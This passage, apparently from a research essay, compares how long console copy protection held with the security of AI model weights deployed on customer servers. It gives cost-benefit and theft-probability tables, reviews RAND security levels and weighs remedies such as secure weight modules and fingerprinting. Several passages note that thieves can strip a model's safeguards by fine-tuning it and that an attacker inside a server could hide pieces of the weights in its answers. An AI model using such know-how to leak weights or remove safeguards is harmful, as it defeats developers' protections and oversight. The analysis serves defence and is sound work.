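The cases are also famous ones, because people give talks about spectacular breaks and about products with a reputation for being unbreakable. The table leaves out set-top boxes that nobody bothered to attack and those that were broken in a week but noticed only on a small forum. Steil's table has the same problem, and he also chose its devices to support an argument.

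Publication lags discovery, sometimes by years. The Xbox Linux Project bypassed the revised Xbox's hidden code within two weeks but didn't explain how until 2005, about three years later. It also kept another exploit in reserve in case Microsoft fixed the one it was using. marcan gave his December 2016 talk from a PlayStation 4 running Linux on firmware 4.05, a year before ordinary owners had an exploit for that version. He said several others had privately reproduced the attack. The Switch's hackers told Google, Nintendo and Nvidia about its flaw around three months before publishing, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare*. The console therefore held for at most ten months, rather than the 13 that the publication date suggests.

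This delay probably grows with the vendor's ability to update the console. A Hacker News commenter points out that quick patches encourage people to withhold an exploit until the console is near the end of its life. Hackers may therefore have had a working break, and kept it secret, for some of the time attributed to updates in the table.

Most of the attackers were hobbyists with little money and no deadline. Domke's remark about investment may explain why companies rarely paid for the first break, though PSJailbreak shows that at least one did. The table gives little indication of how long any of these products would have held against a well-funded team.

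## What the record predicts for model weights

Microsoft and Sony kept selling consoles after customers extracted many of their secrets. A developer that puts a closed model on customers' servers has more to lose from a single breach, but it also has advantages that console makers lacked, such as knowing who has each machine.

### One copy is enough

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues explained why copy protection tends to fail for music and films. They assumed that some buyers of any widely distributed work will manage to copy it, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast networks connect those people. Under these assumptions, protection can delay the first leak but cannot prevent it. After the leak, anyone who can find the shared copy can ignore the protection on all the others. They wrote that copy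 protection typically held for months to years, which also fits most of the consoles.

They applied the argument only to "widely distributed" secrets, meaning those sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and set aside industrial and military secrets. Weights on a hundred customers' servers are somewhere in between, because every customer gets the same model but the developer knows all the customers by name.

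On the other hand, theft can harm the developer even if only the first of the three assumptions holds. A leaked film costs the studio little until many people copy it, whereas a rival developer or a government can profit from stolen weights without sharing them.

A RAND report (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, estimates that the most capable models take up terabytes of storage. Few people own computers that could run them, so a leaked model might spread more slowly than a film. Slower spread would limit the harm to the public but would not help a developer whose rival has the file.

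If a phone's Widevine key leaks, Google can cut the phone off from new films. But someone who steals a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. According to RAND, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

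A thief can also strip out a model's safeguards. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues note in their research agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), that researchers have done this by training a model further on relatively few examples, and that the model kept its full abilities.

### What an attack is worth

Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox to cost each owner more than the price of ten games, about $600. Someone who steals model weights gains much more, because they get the result of training without paying for it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

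Not every thief can make $200 million worth of use of a model, though, and some have a lot to lose. An attack is worth trying if

*pV* > *C* + *qL*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack works, *V* is what the weights are worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost of trying, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the attacker's loss if caught. The table uses invented values, with *p* at 50% and *q* at 20% for every attacker.

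| Attacker | *V* | *C* | *L* | *pV* | *C* + *qL* | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer company that wants to stop paying fees | $10 million | $2 million | $100 million | $5 million | $22 million | No |
| Customer's employee who wants to sell a copy | $2 million | $0.1 million | $3 million | $1 million | $0.7 million | Yes |
| State that wants the model | $200 million | $2 million | $5 million | $100 million | $3 million | Yes |

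With these values, the contract deters the company, because a lawsuit would cost it far more than the fees, but not the employee, who has less to lose. To deter the state through cost alone, the developer would have to raise *C* from $2 million to more than $99 million. The parts for the cheapest interposer that works on current server memory cost $159.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drafts security requirements for AI developers, assumes an even stronger attacker. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, which can last for years and have a budget of up to $1 billion. According to RAND, the full price of an attack is a poor guide to what a state will attempt. States reuse their laboratories and tools, so one more attack costs them much less than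 it would cost a newcomer.

The console record has no real counterpart to a state attacker. Hobbyists did most of the console hacking, and they usually announced their results. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about never became public. A state that copied weights from a customer's server would probably keep quiet too, and the developer might still believe its protection had held.

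### Known customers and short-lived models

The developer also has advantages. It has perhaps a hundred customers, while Sony has tens of millions, and it can choose them and write audits and penalties into their contracts. Biddle and colleagues thought companies were less of a threat than consumers because companies mostly try to stay within the law and police their own networks.

A server for a leading AI model also costs much more than a console. Console makers sold their hardware below cost, so every added security circuit increased the loss. A customer who buys such a server can pay for sensors, a stronger case and regular inspections.

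Customers may also have little reason to attack. They can already run the model on their own data as much as they like, similar to how Xbox One owners could run their own programs in developer mode. An attack would mainly let them avoid the fees, remove the model's restrictions or sell a copy.

Finally, a newer model may replace the protected one within a year or two, in which case the protection has to last perhaps 18 months. Three of the eight consoles, the PlayStation 3, the PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One, went that long without a public break. At least four went that long without a break that ordinary owners could use, but that count doesn't matter for weights because one skilled attacker is enough.

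The developer is in a worse position than the comparison with consoles suggests, because a new console came with new protections. A new model usually runs on servers that have been on sale for some time, so attackers may have had years to study the hardware before the model arrives. The customer can also keep the encrypted files and wait for someone to find the next flaw.

A model's short commercial life protects the developer's income more than public safety, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

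### One theft among many sites

Suppose a developer has *n* customer sites, and the chance of a theft at each is *p* a year. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 100 sites and a 1% chance at each, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Yearly chance at each site | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
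| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Nobody has measured *p* for a closed model on a customer's premises, so the table can only show how good the protection has to be. If the model stays in use for two years, the 63% rises to 87%. To keep the total risk below 5% over two years at 100 sites, the developer would need to keep *p* to about one in 3,900 per year at each site.

Some sites will also be less safe than others. If 100 sites each have a yearly chance of 0.1%, the total is 9.5%, but if one of them is careless and has a 20% chance, the total rises to 28%. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post by elsiejang1, makes the same point about developers that use several kinds of chip, since weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre that handles them. As far as public documents showed, only NVIDIA's accelerators offered confidential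 computing on the chip itself.

Thefts at different sites are independent if learning of one doesn't change the estimated risk at the others. A class break makes them dependent because the same method works at every site. Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance of theft in an ordinary year, but every year there is a 10% chance that somebody finds a class break, which raises each site's chance to 5%. The chance of at least one theft among 100 sites is about 9.5% in an ordinary year and 99% in a year with a class break. The overall yearly chance is 0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 99%, or about 18.5%, nearly twice the figure for ordinary years.

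Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. The average chance per site in this example is 0.59%, which gives 45% in the formula, but the true figure is lower because thefts cluster in the bad years. A year with 50 thefts is far worse for a console maker than a year with one, whereas a model developer has lost nearly everything after the first theft, unless the later thieves are more dangerous.

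Researchers have already published two attacks, TEE.fail and DDRop, that work on whole families of server processors. A developer that relies on those processors alone to protect its weights should therefore assume that this protection can already be broken.

### Two readings of the console record

The Xbox One is the best precedent for a model developer. Its first public break came after ten years and eight months, about seven times the 18 months that a model might need protection. Its long-term keys stayed secure until the Bliss attack, which works only on early consoles. Microsoft achieved this on a console priced for households. Nobody appears to have publicly extracted weights from a GPU in confidential mode.

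The strongest reason to expect attackers to succeed is that vendors have not built their on-premises systems like the Xbox One. NVIDIA's design sends the key that decrypts the weights to the main processor, whose memory an owner can tap, and the chipmakers do not promise to stop physical attacks. The first Xbox, which sent its key over an exposed bus, and PowerDVD's enclave are closer precedents.

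The order of events also favours the attacker. Researchers published TEE.fail in October 2025, seven months before NVIDIA announced Google's preview, so the time held for that part of the protection would be negative.

Gekker and colleagues list on-premises inference among the uses of confidential computing, but they write that its designers did not build it to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

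The reading of the record that favors attackers fits 2026 systems better, because their owners can reach the parts the protection depends on. The Xbox One is better evidence of what a purpose-built machine could do. The difference may not matter much for an ordinary business customer, since fear of a lawsuit probably protects the weights better than the hardware does.

### Whether AI tools shorten these times

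How long consoles lasted before they were broken partly reflects how few people had the skill to break them. If AI tools let more people do this work, or let the same people do it faster, those times overestimate how long similar protections would last now.

Bliss is the best example from 2026, because Gaasedelen was new to glitching and used AI tools extensively. Finding the right timing took millions of automatic restarts, but a million take only about three days at the four a second assumed earlier. He therefore probably spent most of his two years understanding the design, which is the part AI can speed up. No one can know how long he would have needed without the tools.

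Gekker and colleagues report that AI systems solved fewer than 14% of real-world coding tasks in early 2024, and that top models solved more than 75% by late 2025. Finding a security flaw is a different task, but it also involves reading and testing unfamiliar code.

AI also helps defenders, since developers can use a model to search the protected software for flaws before release and to write patches faster. But AI-written code often contains new flaws, and by early 2026 about half of Google's new code was AI-generated, according to Gekker and colleagues. Some flaws also can't be patched, such as those in the memory encryption of processors already sold.

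AI therefore probably shortens the life of a protection most when the flaw is in hardware that nobody can update. It does little for an attacker who cannot get near the server. If 100 sites have independent risks, doubling each site's yearly chance of theft from 1% to 2% would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft from 63% to 87%.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection for weights by the strongest attacker that it should stop:

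| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, logs of access |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few copies, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
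| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for each kind of attacker. It then assigned defences to its security levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

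RAND wrote its security levels for developers guarding their own premises. At SL3, the developer or a high-end security firm controls access to the data centre and searches the rooms for unauthorised devices. On a customer's site, the customer controls access, and its technicians can spend as long as they like alone with the machine. They are in effect insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop. A developer that ships weights to an ordinary customer's server room therefore does not meet even SL3 in full, however good its software is.

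According to elsiejang1's summary, SL4 requires an enclave that resists physical attack, generates the key that encrypts the weights and never releases it, and runs only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. Current GPUs do not meet the physical attack requirement. On-premises delivery also appears to miss the key requirement, because the developer encrypts the weights beforehand and sends the key in from outside.

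In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft begins with the measures that take longest, because chipmakers need years to add security features to their processors.

### What each remedy would have stopped

The past breaks suggest which remedies are worth paying for. The table compares them with three kinds of failure.

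| Remedy | Opening the machine, as with the first Xbox, Bliss and DDRop | Software flaw, as with the PlayStation 4 and Mior | Stolen key used elsewhere, as with HDCP and PowerDVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure that erases keys | Usually | No | No |
| Secure weight module | Usually | Mostly | Mostly |
| Separate keys and approved chips for each site | No | No | Yes |
| Marked copies of the weights | Deters some owners | Deters some owners | Deters some owners |
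| Inspection | Sometimes | No | No |
| Keeping the model off customers' premises | Yes, for customers | Mostly | Yes |

#### Enclosures

A tamper-responsive enclosure surrounds the machine with sensors and erases the keys if somebody opens it. It would have made the attacks by Huang, Hotz and GliGli much harder, because they all had to open a console. The same is true of the interposer attacks on servers, all of which require access to the memory slots. An enclosure would not have helped against the USB stick that broke the PlayStation 3 or the software attacks on AMD's security processor.

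Erasing the keys is also less drastic for a server than for a console. A false alarm can permanently disable a console, but the developer can issue a server a new key after an inspection, so some hours or days of work are lost rather than the machine.

Good enclosures for whole AI servers are not yet available. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, because the data there is unencrypted during computation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say that techniques to resist well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, still need more research. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, also list anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem.

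#### A secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a "secure weight module", a device that holds the weights and does all the computation inside one sealed boundary. The leaders they consulted in industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among possible AI security projects. Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys with similar sealed devices, called hardware security modules. Those contain fairly simple circuits, but a secure weight module would have to contain the equivalent of a full GPU.

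The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. It would load the weights into memory that can be written only once, then accept requests and return answers through fixed circuits. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations. Because the module would have very little software, its owner could not reach the weights through the kind of ordinary software bug that attackers used against the PlayStation 3. The simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that parts of it are secure.

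A server has to keep the weights inside while sending out answers, and an attacker who gained control inside it could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. RAND's suggested limit for researchers at SL3 is 400 kilobytes of output an hour, and at that rate copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A customer's server needs to send much more. At 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and four bytes a token, sending a terabyte would take about eight years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the whole file, which would cut this to under ten months.

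Customers can also train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, without breaking any protection. Gekker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They suggest adding noise to the answers and monitoring requests for suspicious patterns. Monitoring is awkward in on-premises products because vendors promise customers that the developer will not see their requests, so the module would have to do it itself.

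The module is not close to being a product. Leading firms estimate that protection against state-level tampering will take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete device to take several years. Until then, developers have to choose among weaker measures.

#### Separate keys and marked copies

If each site has its own encryption key, a key stolen from one customer does not open another customer's file. Unrelated keys would have helped both the first Xbox and HDCP 1. The developer can also refuse to release the next model to the site where the key was stolen, and can accept attestation only from the chips it delivered, which would have stopped the trick used against PowerDVD. None of this protects the weights after one customer has decrypted them, because every site's copy decrypts to the same model.

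The developer could make each copy slightly different. Biddle and colleagues call this fingerprinting, and distinguish it from ordinary watermarking, in which every player has to recognise the same mark. Only the publisher needs to know how to read a fingerprint, so no device contains a secret that its owner could extract.

Customers who compare or combine their copies can damage the mark. Suppose the true value of one weight is 0.500, and the developer gives customer A 0.501 and customer B 0.499. Averaging the two gives 0.500 and removes the mark. A real mark would spread over many weights, and the developer could choose patterns that survive some averaging, but a thief might still blur the mark by training the model further.

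Fingerprints deter by raising *q*, the chance of getting caught, so they should deter companies more than film pirates, because a company under contract has a name, an address and money to lose. Fingerprints are useless against a state that never lets its copy out. Biddle and colleagues also doubted that a statistical match would easily convince a court.

#### Inspection

Inspectors could look for interposers and altered parts. Thiergart and colleagues recommend examining critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These inspections would catch a device left in place, such as a modchip, but may miss an interposer that someone fits and removes between inspections.

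Permanent inspectors would close that gap. Gekker and colleagues, writing about audits of AI companies, point to the United States, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at every nuclear power station. Placing two inspectors at each of 100 customer sites would cost $40 million a year, at an illustrative $200,000 per inspector. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market.

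Cameras and sealed server rooms would be cheaper. They work best against a dishonest employee, because the company has its own reasons to help catch that person. If the company itself is stealing the weights, it may control the cameras.

#### Keeping the most capable models off customers' premises

A developer can also decline to ship its best models. Of the remedies here, only this one completely removes the split, in Schneier and Shostack's terms, between the customer who holds the machine and the developer who owns the data.

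Thieves can still attack weights kept in the developer's own data centres, and RAND's report is mostly about that danger. But the developer controls the building, can vet the staff and has far fewer sites to defend. If each site has a 0.1% chance of theft per year, going from 100 sites to 10 cuts the yearly chance of at least one theft from 9.5% to 1%. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each group of machines that holds the weights in a single building, with physical limits on how fast data can leave it.

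Customers who cannot send their data off-site would lose access to the best models. They can already use open-weight models instead, and a developer could give them its smaller or older models. Streaming services similarly send low-resolution video to devices with weak protection, so that if one leaks, the pirate gets only an inferior copy.

Developers may also have less reason to deploy their most capable models outside their own buildings. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of these models' value to come from the developer's own automated research rather than from serving customers. If so, the developer would give up relatively little income by keeping the models in-house, and a stolen copy would be worth more than ever.
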